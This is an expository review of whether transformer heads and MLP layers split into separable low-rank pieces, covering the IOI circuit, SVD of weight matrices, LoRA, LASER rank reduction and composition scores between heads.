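# Whether transformer computation decomposes into separable low-rank subfunctions

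## What the hypothesis claims and the terms it uses

A transformer is the type of neural network used in current language models. It takes text split into tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It does this through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the information at each position separately. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out a trained network's algorithm from its weights and internal activity. Much of their work treats attention heads and MLP layers as the smallest units. For example, a researcher switches off a head, measures which ability the model loses, and names the head after that ability.

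According to the hypothesis of separable low-rank subfunctions, heads and MLP layers are too coarse as units. A single head would be a sum of small pieces, each using a narrow part of the available information and performing its own function. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) state the idea most directly in *Beyond Components*, where they treat heads and MLP layers as sums of mutually perpendicular subfunctions. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) train small pieces that add up to the weights of a whole small language model. The hypothesis is appealing because reverse engineering needs parts that can be studied largely in isolation. If heads are not such parts, an explanation written in terms of heads will combine functions that are separate in the model.

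### The residual stream, heads and MLP layers

Many of the experiments use GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and at every token position it carries a vector of 768 numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. It starts out as a vector that stands for the token and its position. Every head and every MLP layer reads from it through a linear map and adds its own output back in, so that at any depth the stream is the starting vector plus everything that earlier components have added. After the last layer one more matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each of roughly 50,000 tokens, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. (The model also rescales the stream before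 each reading, a step that the formulas below leave out.)

A head computes three vectors of only 64 numbers each from the 768 numbers at each position: a query, a key and a value. The score for how relevant position j is to position i is the dot product of the query at i with the key at j, divided by 8 (the square root of 64). A softmax turns these scores into attention weights that sum to 1. The head then averages the value vectors using those weights, maps the average back up to 768 numbers and adds it to the stream at position i.

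Elhage and colleagues showed that two matrices capture an attention head's computation. Write x_i for the stream at position i, and W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O for the head's query, key, value and output weights. Before scaling, the score is x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, where W_QK = W_QᵀW_K is the QK matrix. The output is the attention-weighted sum of W_OV x_j over the positions j, where W_OV = W_O W_V is the OV matrix. The QK matrix determines which tokens the head attends to, and the OV matrix determines what it copies from them and where in the stream it writes the copy. Both matrices are 768 by 768, with 589,824 entries, but each is the product of two factors with 49,152 entries apiece, and its input is reduced to 64 numbers between them.

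MLP layers have no such bottleneck. An input matrix expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, the nonlinear function GELU acts on each one separately, and an output matrix reduces the result to 768. Because GELU comes between them, the two matrices can't be multiplied into one the way a head's value and output matrices can.

### Rank and singular directions

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can read from, which always equals the number it can write to. A rank-one matrix has the form uvᵀ. It takes the dot product of its input with a reading direction v and multiplies a writing direction u by the result, so the part of the input perpendicular to v has no effect. A matrix of rank r can be written as a sum of r rank-one matrices, but not as a sum of fewer. In GPT-2 small, each head's QK and OV matrices have rank at most 64, the head dimension, out of a possible 768.

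The singular value decomposition (SVD) is the standard way to find such a sum. It writes any matrix as

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

where the reading directions v all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, the writing directions u likewise, and the strengths σ are positive and run from largest to smallest. One term of the sum is a singular direction. Cutting the sum off after k terms gives the closest matrix of rank k, if closeness means squared error over the entries.

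A matrix of two rows and two columns is enough to show what the hypothesis is after. Let e₁ = (1,0) and e₂ = (0,1), and take

M = 3·e₁e₁ᵀ + 2·e₂e₂ᵀ

The input (1,0) gives the output (3,0), which comes entirely from the first piece. The second piece reads only the second coordinate, which is zero here, so deleting that piece would not change the output. On (0,1), only the second piece contributes, and on (1,1), both contribute to the output (3,2). The hypothesis is that the matrices in real heads and layers also contain many pieces, only a few of which contribute on any one input.

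### A test case with a known circuit

Researchers find out which parts of a model are in use by ablation, which means removing or replacing a part and seeing how the output changes. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used ablation to study indirect object identification (IOI), a task that has since become a standard benchmark. The model reads a sentence such as "Mary and John went out; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". They built their prompts from 15 templates, 100 first names and a short list of places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time. The average gap was 3.56, which makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower figure of 79.7% for the same model because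 it measures accuracy, which is how often the model produces the one expected token, while the 99.3% only compares two names.

Wang's group traced the behaviour to a circuit, a subset of the model's components that produces most of it. The circuit consists of 26 heads in seven classes. (Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.) At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and write into the residual stream that the name has occurred before. Four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, where S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the sentence. There it changes the queries of the name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, so that they attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". The name movers copy whichever name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues passed names directly through these heads' OV matrices, the same name was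 among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the correct name's logit. The model kept 87% of its logit difference when every head outside the circuit was ablated.

One result from this work hints at structure finer than whole heads. The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for which position to avoid. The group replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences, in which one or both signals pointed the wrong way. The effects of the two signals nearly added. The logit difference was about 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal (each set to 1 when correct and −1 when reversed), with an average error of 7% of the original difference. Separate subfunctions would be expected to add like this. But the experiment replaced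 the outputs of all four heads together, so it doesn't show whether any single head sends both signals.

The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the missing part's output. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later components depend on the part's average output as if it were a constant. They instead used mean ablation, which substitutes the average output over a set of reference prompts. Each of their reference prompts contained three unrelated names, so the average preserved the information that a head was writing a name, but not which name.

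The logit difference compares only two tokens. To compare the whole output, researchers use the KL divergence between the original model's probabilities P and the altered model's probabilities Q, which is the sum over all tokens t of P(t)·log(P(t)/Q(t)). It is 0 when P and Q are identical. If the original model gives two tokens 50% each and the altered model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.51. An altered model can keep "Mary" well ahead of "John" and still have a high KL divergence if the probabilities of other tokens have changed.

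### Four claims and what would refute them

The hypothesis bundles together four claims, and evidence for the weaker ones often ends up as support for the stronger ones.

The weakest claim is that the weights have low rank. This is true of QK and OV matrices by design. In GPT-2 small, the design limits their rank to 64, and the trained matrices reach that maximum. Ahmad and colleagues report a rank of 64 for the QK matrices and 65 for the OV matrices, where the extra one comes from constant terms that they fold in. The claim is therefore informative only if it means that a few of the 64 directions account for nearly all of a matrix's magnitude, or that MLP matrices, which could have rank 768, are close to matrices of much lower rank. It would be refuted if the singular values fell off slowly and removing the weak directions damaged the model's output on ordinary text.

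The next claim is that one behaviour uses few directions, which depends on the inputs as much as on the weights. To test it, a researcher takes prompts of one kind, keeps a handful of directions in each matrix, ablates the others and measures the KL divergence. If the divergence stays large until most of the directions are restored, the claim is false for that behaviour. If the same number of random directions does just as well, the selection hasn't identified directions specific to the behaviour. The claim can hold even if the weights don't have low rank. The matrix M in the example above has full rank, but the input (1,0) uses only one of its two directions. A positive result may also come from the narrowness of the prompts. IOI prompts differ in little besides two names, a place, an object and a template, so the vectors that reach a head may span few dimensions whatever the head's weights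 are. Directions that these prompts don't use may still be used on other text.

Separability is a stronger condition. Pieces are separable if, on any input, removing any combination of the pieces not needed for that input leaves the output unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues state the equivalent condition that every subset that includes the needed pieces must be enough to produce the same output. This is demanding because it covers every combination. If two pieces write opposite vectors that cancel, removing both changes nothing but removing either one changes the output, so a test that removes all the supposedly idle pieces at once would wrongly pass them. Testing single removals can also mislead. GPT-2 small still did well at IOI when Wang's group knocked out any one MLP layer after the first, but it could no longer do the task when they knocked out all of those layers together.

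A single harmful combination of supposedly unneeded pieces refutes separability for a proposed set of pieces. Confirming separability is harder because 60 unneeded pieces have more than a billion billion subsets, so a test can only sample them or search for the worst. The IOI circuit shows what such a search can find, though at the level of whole heads. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally contribute little took over the copying. They called eight of these backup name movers. A naive removal test would have classed the most important heads in the circuit as unneeded. The group then checked whether their 26 heads were the complete mechanism by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and comparing the two. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a greedy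 search for bad subsets found gaps of up to 3.09, compared with the full model's original logit difference of 3.56. Smaller pieces could compensate for one another in the same way.

Separability is also trivially true if the pieces are large enough. If the whole model counts as one piece, there are no idle pieces to remove. The claim is therefore meaningful only if the pieces must also be small, which is one reason researchers work with rank-one pieces.

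The strongest claim is that each piece does one intelligible job. To test it, researchers look at the text on which a piece is active and try to describe what the piece responds to and how it changes the output. The claim is weakened if a piece is active on two unrelated kinds of text, or if the description fails to predict the piece's activity on new text. Even a rank-one piece can do two jobs, because the dot product of an input with the reading direction can be positive or negative, and the piece writes u in one case and −u in the other. Bushnaq and colleagues found that some of their pieces seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on the sign. A piece can also pass the separability test and still be unintelligible. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for their working assumption that a singular direction corresponds to an interpretable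 subroutine with a causal role.

### Why low rank does not say what the pieces are

Behind the two stronger claims lies a problem of plain algebra. Suppose a matrix M has rank r, and write it as a product UV, where U has r columns and V has r rows. Each column of U times the matching row of V is a rank-one piece, and the r pieces add up to M. Now take any invertible r-by-r matrix A. Since A times its inverse is the identity,

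UV = (UA)(A⁻¹V)

and the columns of UA with the rows of A⁻¹V form another set of r rank-one pieces with the same sum. If A only rescales or reorders, the pieces stay the same. Almost any other A gives new ones. For a head with r = 64, A has 4,096 entries to choose, and every choice gives the same matrix and so the same behaviour on every input.

In the small example, let U have columns (3,0) and (0,2), let V be the identity, and let A have rows (1,1) and (0,1). The new first piece reads the first coordinate minus the second and writes along (3,0). The new second piece reads the second coordinate and writes along (3,2). The two pieces still sum to M. But on the input (0,1), only one piece of the original split contributes to the output, whereas both new pieces do. The first contributes (−3,0) and the second (3,2), which sum to the correct output, (0,2).

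The same freedom exists inside every trained head. Elhage and colleagues point out that the queries, keys, values and residual stream have no privileged basis, which means nothing in the architecture ties a feature to a particular coordinate. The 64 numbers in a value vector come from one choice of A among infinitely many, so it makes little sense to ask what any one of them is for.

The SVD gives a unique split by requiring perpendicular directions, provided no two strengths are equal. This requirement is mathematically convenient, but a network has no obvious reason to use perpendicular directions. Elhage and colleagues note that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the earlier MLP layers together have about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so the model probably keeps information in superposition, with more features than dimensions and some interference between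 them. A space of 768 dimensions can hold at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so if there are more features than that, some must overlap. If a head's real jobs read from overlapping directions, the SVD's directions will not match them.

The right way to split a matrix depends on the inputs the model receives as well as on the weights. In the example, if the model receives only (1,0) and (0,1), the SVD uses one piece at a time. If it receives only (1,0) and (1,1), the other split of the same matrix uses fewer pieces. On (1,1), its first piece reads 1 − 1 = 0, so only its second piece contributes, while the SVD needs both of its pieces.

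## Low rank in attention heads and weight matrices, 2020 to 2023

Researchers found low rank in transformers several times before anyone tried to divide an attention head into functions. Most were studying other questions, such as how many heads a layer should have or how to retrain or shrink a large model efficiently. Their results support the claim that weights, or changes to weights, have low rank, and some also support the claim that one behaviour needs few directions. None of these experiments tested whether the low-rank pieces are separable.

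### The limit that comes from head size

The QK and OV matrices in GPT-2 small have rank at most 64 because the model divides its 768 numbers per position among 12 heads. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) set head sizes this way, and most later models kept the rule, because it keeps the number of attention parameters the same however many heads a layer has. With 24 heads per layer, each head's matrices would have rank at most 32. The limit means that each head reads from and writes to only a small part of the residual stream, so particular heads can communicate through narrow channels. Elhage and colleagues' composition score is one way to look for these channels.

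Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, proved that small heads cannot produce some attention patterns. For a text of n tokens, a head's attention weights form an n-by-n table P, in which each column holds one token's attention across the text and sums to 1. The theorem assumes that the token vectors, queries and keys all have dimension d. If d is at least n and the token vectors are linearly independent, some choice of query and key weights produces any given P with positive entries exactly. If d is smaller than n, there are choices of token vectors and P for which no query and key weights produce P.

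The first half is proved by constructing the weights. Because the n token vectors are linearly independent, some linear map sends each one to its own coordinate. Query and key weights that begin with this map can produce any n-by-n table of scores. Choosing the table √d·log P makes the attention weights equal P, because the head divides scores by √d, the softmax exponentiates them, and the columns of P already sum to 1. A counterexample proves the second half. If d is 1 and two tokens have the vectors 1 and 0, the second token's query is 0 whatever the weights are. Both of its scores are then 0, so it always splits its attention 50/50, and no choice of weights can produce a different split such as 75/25.

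The same reasoning applies to a small head in a wide model. A head of size k produces a table of scores with rank at most k, and adding a constant to a whole column is the only change that leaves the softmax output the same. So if log P has rank above k + 1, the head cannot produce the attention pattern P exactly. GPT-2 small takes up to 1,024 tokens and has heads of size 64, so each head can exactly produce almost none of the conceivable attention patterns over a long text.

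Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested for the effect in BERT-large, a 24-layer Google model with 1,024 numbers per position, by varying the number of heads while keeping the model at 336 million parameters. On the SQuAD question-answering test, the F1 score was 90.89 with 8 heads, 90.61 with 16 and 90.45 with 32. With 8 heads, the head size is 128, which was also the length of the texts during most of BERT's training. The score therefore starts to fall when the head size drops below the text length, as expected from the theorem. But the whole decline is less than half a point, and it may not be due to rank alone, because changing the number of heads also changes other things.

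Exact reproduction of a pattern is also a demanding standard. Suppose that each position in a text has its own angle θ, and that the QK matrix reads only the cosine and the sine of that angle. The score between positions i and j is then

c·(cos θᵢ cos θⱼ + sin θᵢ sin θⱼ) = c·cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)

which is highest where the two angles agree. If c is large enough, every token attends almost entirely to the position with the matching angle. This takes rank 2, although a table in which every token attends to a different position is of the kind that a head of size 64 cannot reproduce exactly over a long text. The price is precision: with 1,024 evenly spaced angles, c would have to be about half a million for the nearest wrong position to score 10 points lower.

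This head also shows why low rank does not imply separate functions. Its QK matrix is a sum of two rank-one pieces, one comparing cosines and one comparing sines, but together they perform one function, matching angles. Without the sine piece, a token at 60 degrees would attend most to a position at 0 degrees. The head needs both pieces for nearly every input, and the same is true of any other two rank-one pieces that add up to the matrix.

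A full-rank matrix can also decompose into separable subfunctions. Suppose 768 English words have perpendicular directions in the residual stream, and a matrix maps each one to the direction of its French translation, all with equal strength. The matrix has full rank, so reducing it to rank 700 must lose some information. Yet on an input that contains one of the words, the other 767 translations contribute nothing, so deleting any combination of them leaves the output unchanged. Someone who looked only at singular values would conclude that the angle-matching head fits the hypothesis better than the translation matrix, when it actually fits worse. The SVD also would not pick out the 768 individual translations, because their strengths are all equal.

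### Low rank in the changes that fine-tuning makes

Fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned from general text and trains it further on a particular task. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked how many adjustable numbers this requires. They put all D of a model's weights in one long vector θ₀ and restricted fine-tuning to

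θ = θ₀ + Pz

where z holds d trainable numbers and P is a fixed random map from d numbers to D. They repeated the training for many values of d. The intrinsic dimension of the task is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the score of ordinary fine-tuning, so if ordinary fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, the target is 76.5%.

MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, has about 3,700 training examples. Its intrinsic dimension was 207 for RoBERTa-large, a model with about 355 million parameters. A similar test on pairs of questions, with 363,000 examples, had an intrinsic dimension of 774 for the same model. These figures come from a version of the method where some of the d numbers scale the size of the change layer by layer. Without this scaling, the figure for MRPC was 322. For BERT-base, an older and smaller model, the intrinsic dimension of MRPC was 1,608. Aghajanyan and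 colleagues also trained a RoBERTa-base model from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. It kept falling, although the model never trained on those tasks.

The 90% target is lenient for tasks with two possible answers, where always giving the more common answer is right at least half the time. Even so, 207 is very small compared with 355 million. Intrinsic dimension differs from matrix rank, however. Each of the 207 numbers changes weights throughout the model, and its change to any one matrix looks random and will generally have full rank. The directions also have no special meaning, since P is random. The success of a few hundred random directions suggests that many different changes to the model would solve the task, but it is not evidence that the model contains a few hundred natural parts.

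Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, took up the idea and moved it to matrix rank. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the original weight matrix W stays frozen and training adjusts only an addition to it:

W + BA

B has r columns and A has r rows, so the added matrix BA has rank at most r. A starts with random entries and B with zeros, so training starts from the unaltered model. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, an attention matrix is 12,288 by 12,288. A rank-one addition has 24,576 trainable numbers, compared with about 151 million in the full matrix.

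Hu and colleagues tried ranks from 1 to 64 on GPT-3. The table gives their accuracies in percent on WikiSQL, where the model turns a question into a database query, and MultiNLI, where it judges whether one sentence follows from another.

| Task and adapted matrices | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 4 | r = 8 | r = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiSQL, query only | 68.8 | 69.6 | 70.5 | 70.4 | 70.0 |
| WikiSQL, query and value | 73.4 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 73.5 |
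| WikiSQL, all four attention matrices | 74.1 | 73.7 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 73.9 |
| MultiNLI, query only | 90.7 | 90.9 | 91.1 | 90.7 | 90.7 |
| MultiNLI, query and value | 91.3 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 91.6 | 91.4 |
| MultiNLI, all four attention matrices | 91.2 | 91.7 | 91.7 | 91.5 | 91.4 |

Fine-tuning all the weights scored 73.8 and 89.5. Results on WikiSQL vary by about half a point between runs, so rank 1 was as good as rank 64 for the query and value matrices together. Hu and colleagues also compared the directions learned at rank 8 with those at rank 64. Only the strongest direction overlapped substantially, and they suspect the others were mostly noise from training.

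Even at rank one, adapting the query and value matrices in all 96 layers of GPT-3 takes 192 additions and 4.7 million trainable numbers. Hu and colleagues treat the query weights of all the heads in a layer as one matrix, so a rank-one addition depends on only one direction in the layer's input but can alter the queries of every head. These additions are parts of a change that spans heads, and nobody had found them inside a head.

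The low rank of the updates also doesn't imply that the weights have low rank, because adding a rank-one matrix to a full-rank matrix usually gives another full-rank matrix. Hu and colleagues say that the weight matrices typically have full rank, although they close by suggesting that low-rank updates might point to low rank in the weights too.

"LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" compares a rank-4 update to the query matrix in layer 48 of GPT-3 with the original matrix. The original matrix had a Frobenius norm of 61.95. Its projection onto the update's directions had a norm of only 0.32, compared with 21.67 for its own four strongest directions and 0.02 for four random ones. The update itself had a norm of 6.91, so fine-tuning had amplified directions that were weak in the original matrix more than twentyfold. This suggests that ranking the pieces of a matrix by strength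 is a poor way to find the ones that a task uses.

Hu and colleagues did not expect small ranks to be enough for every task, and gave the example of a task in a language the model had never learned. John Schulman and others at Thinking Machines tested this more systematically in *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512, with separately tuned learning rates, and compared them with ordinary fine-tuning. On two collections of worked examples, one for following instructions and one for reasoning, high-rank updates learned as fast as ordinary fine-tuning. Low-rank updates kept pace at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. Low-rank updates also worked better on the MLP matrices than on the attention matrices that Hu and colleagues had adapted. Rank 128 on the MLPs beat rank 256 on attention, with about the same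 number of trainable parameters.

In reinforcement learning, where the model tries a problem and receives a reward for a correct answer, a rank-1 update was enough to match ordinary fine-tuning on two sets of mathematics problems. Thinking Machines attribute this to how little information the rewards carry. About 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each give roughly 320,000 right-or-wrong signals, each carrying at most one bit. A rank-1 update to every matrix of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million numbers, more than enough to store that information. Worked examples carry information in every token, so they use up the update's capacity much faster.

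On this account, the rank that fine-tuning needs depends on how much there is to learn from the training data, not on how many functions are involved. In a larger run on harder mathematics, models with low-rank updates learned to backtrack and check their own work, as the fully fine-tuned model did. It would be odd to count these behaviors as one function because they fit in a low-rank update. However, the model may already have had them, and the update may only have made them more frequent.

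### Removing the weak directions from trained weights

In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) reduce the rank of trained weight matrices. Their method, LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), has three settings: the type of matrix (query, key, value, output, or either of the two in an MLP), the layer, and the fraction of the maximum rank to keep. They compute the SVD of the chosen matrix, keep that fraction of its directions, starting with the largest singular values, and put the reduced matrix back into the model without retraining. They search over the settings for the reduction that helps most.

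Their most detailed study uses GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and publicly available training data, and CounterFact, a collection of factual questions with three paraphrases each. One of the facts is that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is French. Reducing the rank in a single layer raised the share of questions for which GPT-J's top prediction was correct from 13.3% to 24.1%. Once the model got a question right, it continued to do so under larger reductions. Among questions the model could already answer, the share for which it also got every paraphrase right rose by about 25 percentage points.

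The effect of reducing a matrix's rank depended heavily on the matrix's type and layer. Large reductions in attention matrices changed accuracy little. In the MLPs, reductions lowered accuracy in the early layers and began to improve it around layer 20. Accuracy often did not fall until well over 90% of a matrix's directions were removed.

Sharma and colleagues then rebuilt the matrix from only the weak directions they had removed. With this matrix, the model answered with very common words or with a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong language. They suggest that the strong and weak directions in the intact model produce conflicting responses, which combine into a wrong answer. Removing the weak directions mostly improved answers about facts that seldom occurred in the training data, for which the correct response would already be faint.

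This is closer to the hypothesis than any of the fine-tuning results, because two parts of one trained matrix have visibly different effects on the same question. It is still far from showing separable functions, because removing the weak directions changed the output, even if for the better. The removed directions were evidently also useful on other text. On samples of its training data, GPT-J's perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely options for the next token) rose from 4.8 to 5.0 with reduced MLP input matrices and to 4.9 with reduced output matrices. The average increase is small, but the increase could be large on a few kinds of text.

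GPT-J uses 4,096 numbers per position, so a matrix that has lost 90% of its directions still has about 400. LASER always removes the weakest directions together, so each setting tests only one combination. GPT-3's fine-tuning drew on weak directions, while GPT-J's factual recall improved when LASER removed them. Both results make sense if singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts on average directions but are a poor guide to which of its actions a given task needs.

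### Why training might lead to low rank

One explanation starts from the gradient, the matrix of small corrections that each training step makes to the weights. Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*, analyse a network with two layers, W₂φ(W₁X). The columns of X are the training inputs, with d numbers each, φ is the activation function, and the network has K outputs. If E is the table of output errors and φ′ the slope of φ, the gradient for the first layer is

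G = [W₂ᵀE ∘ φ′(W₁X)]Xᵀ

where ∘ multiplies two tables entry by entry. Without an activation function, φ′ would be 1 everywhere, and G would have rank at most K, because every correction passes back through only K outputs. Earlier work by several of the same researchers had proved low-rank training for linear networks of this kind. A smooth activation function such as GELU, which GPT-2 uses, nearly preserves the limit when the first-layer weights start small, since its slope hardly varies near zero. The slope of ReLU, another common choice, jumps from 0 to 1 at zero however small the input is, and multiplying by such a table can raise the rank a great deal.

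Xu and colleagues prove that the initial weights and the first gradient determine a block of 2K directions in which most of the first layer's training takes place. They bound the change outside the block at each step, and the bound depends on how far the gradient's K strongest directions have turned since the start and on the size of its next singular value. In one experiment with 32 input dimensions and K = 4 classes, the 24 directions outside the block changed much more slowly in a network with the smooth function ELU than in one with ReLU. The pattern also appeared in deeper networks, with other training algorithms and with less artificial data. MLPs that were low-rank from the start classified images nearly as well as full-rank ones when they were initialized in the right directions.

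The theorem's assumptions exclude language models. It requires fewer than d/2 outputs, whereas GPT-2 small has 768 numbers per position and chooses among roughly 50,000 tokens. A block of 2K directions, where K is the number of outputs, would then be larger than the whole space. The theorem also assumes that the second layer stays fixed during training, that the inputs are rescaled so their dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that there is no attention. Experiments suggest that some of these assumptions can be relaxed, but the models tested were classifiers with few classes. The theorem describes the change in the weights from their starting values, so a matrix that starts with full rank can still have full rank after a low-rank change.

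Even where the theorem holds, it does not divide the block into functions. The 2K directions contain whatever the network has learned about all K classes together, and the rank doesn't determine whether each class has its own directions or all the classes share them.

Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, may be another source of low rank in attention heads. The penalty on a singular direction of strength σ in a QK matrix is smallest when the query weights and the key weights each contribute a factor of √σ, and it is then proportional to σ. The penalty over the whole head is therefore proportional to the sum of the strengths, and penalties of that form tend to eliminate weak directions. The singular values of GPT-2's OV matrices show that any such effect left most of the 64 available directions in place.

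### Reading singular vectors through the vocabulary

In 2022, two researchers at the AI company Conjecture tried to find out what individual singular directions are for, using only the model's weights. They worked mainly with GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 attention heads. They computed the SVD of an OV or MLP matrix and took a singular vector with the same dimension as the residual stream. Multiplying this vector by the unembedding matrix, which maps the residual stream to logits, gave every token in the vocabulary a score, and they listed the highest-scoring tokens.

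Many of the lists have an obvious theme. The directions of head 10 in layer 22 look like aspects of one broad subject. One gives words for writing, two give words for recordings, others give journals and newspapers, and the seventh gives words related to social media, especially Twitter. Head 3 of the same layer has separate directions for frost, water, killing and animals, with no common subject. The strongest direction of a head usually gives only very common words. Opposite ends of a direction can also have different themes, such as fire and ice in one direction of head 3. The themes disappeared when the researchers applied the method to random matrices.

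They then counted the readable directions in the MLP input matrices of GPT-2 medium. They read the token lists for 40 directions in each of the 24 layers, 960 in all, and accepted a direction if about 70 to 80% of its tokens fitted a theme. The share of readable directions rose with depth, and most directions in the first five or so layers were unreadable. They also had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions of every MLP matrix in three sizes of GPT-2, and used a second GPT-3 prompt to check each label. By this count, 40 to 50% of the directions were readable in early layers and 80 to 90% in late ones. Weaker directions were less readable than stronger ones in the human count, but about equally readable in the GPT-3 count. The researchers considered GPT-3 prone to inventing themes, so the human count is probably more reliable.

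A causal test gave more modest results. The researchers deleted the "fire" direction from head 3 and gave the model a prompt that made "fire" a very likely next word. This lowered the word's log-probability more than deleting other directions did, while deleting an "ice" direction raised it. Separate functions should produce this kind of selective effect. But deleting one direction from one head or MLP was rarely enough to change the model's overall behavior, apparently because many layers do similar work. The method also failed on QK matrices, so it doesn't explain what determines where a head attends. The researchers suspected that attention often depends on grammar or position, which lists of words would not reveal.

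The singular values of these OV matrices drop steeply over the first few, then decline slowly and roughly exponentially to about 0.6 at the 64th, where they reach the rank limit. This pattern does not suggest a head with only a handful of functions, and the authors took the slow decline as a sign that the head uses most of the space available to it. The first version of the graph hid the decline because it continued past 64 on a logarithmic scale, and the fall to zero there was so large that all the earlier values looked alike. The authors redrew the graph after readers complained.

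The misleading graph prompted the objection that when two singular values are nearly equal, a slight change to the matrix can rotate the corresponding singular vectors by a large angle. For example, if a 2×2 diagonal matrix has diagonal entries 1.02 and 1.00, replacing both zeros with 0.01 rotates its singular vectors by 22.5 degrees. If the diagonal entries are 3 and 2, the same change rotates them by about half a degree. In a head with closely spaced singular values, the SVD may therefore return mixtures of the directions that the model uses. One author accepted the point but thought the singular values in the redrawn graph were far enough apart that this was not the main effect. The spacing matters most among the weaker directions, which were also harder to interpret by hand.

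Other readers pointed out that the SVD cannot recover all the features a model holds in superposition. The authors agreed, and thought a singular vector might therefore be a kind of average of several related directions. An average of "frost", "snow" and "ice" would still produce a readable list of words, so readable lists can't show that the SVD has found the units the model itself uses. In 2026, researchers directly studied whether the SVD finds those units.

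One commenter brought up latent semantic analysis, a decades-old technique for searching documents. It applies the SVD to a table of how often each word occurs in each document, and the resulting directions also have recognisable themes, even though a table of word counts doesn't perform separate functions. Themes may appear whenever the SVD is applied to numbers that reflect which words occur together, as a language model's weights do. The comparison with random matrices doesn't rule this out, because random matrices contain no word statistics.

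Several readers wanted a test of how much the model depends on these directions. One suggested removing every direction related to "fire" from the layers' direct contributions to the output, then checking whether accuracy collapses on sentences that continue with that word. Another asked what would happen if someone deleted all the unreadable directions at once, or all the readable ones. The authors had not tried either deletion, and guessed that each would do so much damage that the result would be hard to interpret.

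## Low-rank channels between attention heads, 2021 to 2026

A direction can yield a readable list of words even if no later part of the model reads it. A direction that one head writes can influence a later head only if the later head reads along it, and since 2024 several groups have used such connections to choose among a head's directions. If a head sends different signals along different directions, it has at least part of the structure the hypothesis predicts.

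### Query, key and value composition

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues distinguished three routes from an earlier head to a later one. Suppose the earlier head adds W_OV u_i to the stream at position i, where u_i is the attention-weighted average of the vectors it read. Write x̄_i for everything else in the stream at that position. The later head's score between positions i and j is then a sum of four terms:

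x_iᵀW_QK x_j = x̄_iᵀW_QK x̄_j + x̄_iᵀW_QK(W_OV u_j) + (W_OV u_i)ᵀW_QK x̄_j + (W_OV u_i)ᵀW_QK(W_OV u_j)

The first term of the attention score doesn't involve the earlier head. In the second, the earlier head's output changes the later head's key at position j, which is key composition. In the third, it changes the query at position i, which is query composition. In the last, it changes both the key and the query. Value composition doesn't change the score. Instead, the later head copies what the earlier head wrote, so the information passes through both OV matrices in turn.

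The IOI circuit contains examples of query and value composition. The S-inhibition heads change the queries of the name movers, and duplicate token head 3.0 writes information that S-inhibition head 7.9 copies through its values. The standard example of key composition is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. After "A B … A", it attends to B and copies it. This relies on a previous token head, such as 4.11 in GPT-2 small, which writes information about the preceding token into each position. The key at B then encodes that A preceded it, and an induction head such as 5.5 can match this key with its query at the second A.

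### The composition score and its chance level

To measure how well two heads are connected, Elhage and colleagues proposed the composition score

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. W is the earlier head's OV matrix. R is the later head's QK matrix for key composition, the transpose of that matrix for query composition, and the later head's OV matrix for value composition. The score is 0 if everything the earlier head writes is perpendicular to everything the later head reads. It reaches 1 only if both matrices have rank one and the directions coincide.

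The SVD shows what the score averages over. Let p_k be the share of R's total squared strength in its k-th reading direction, q_l the share of W's in its l-th writing direction, and θ_kl the angle between those two directions. Then

C² = Σ p_k q_l cos²θ_kl

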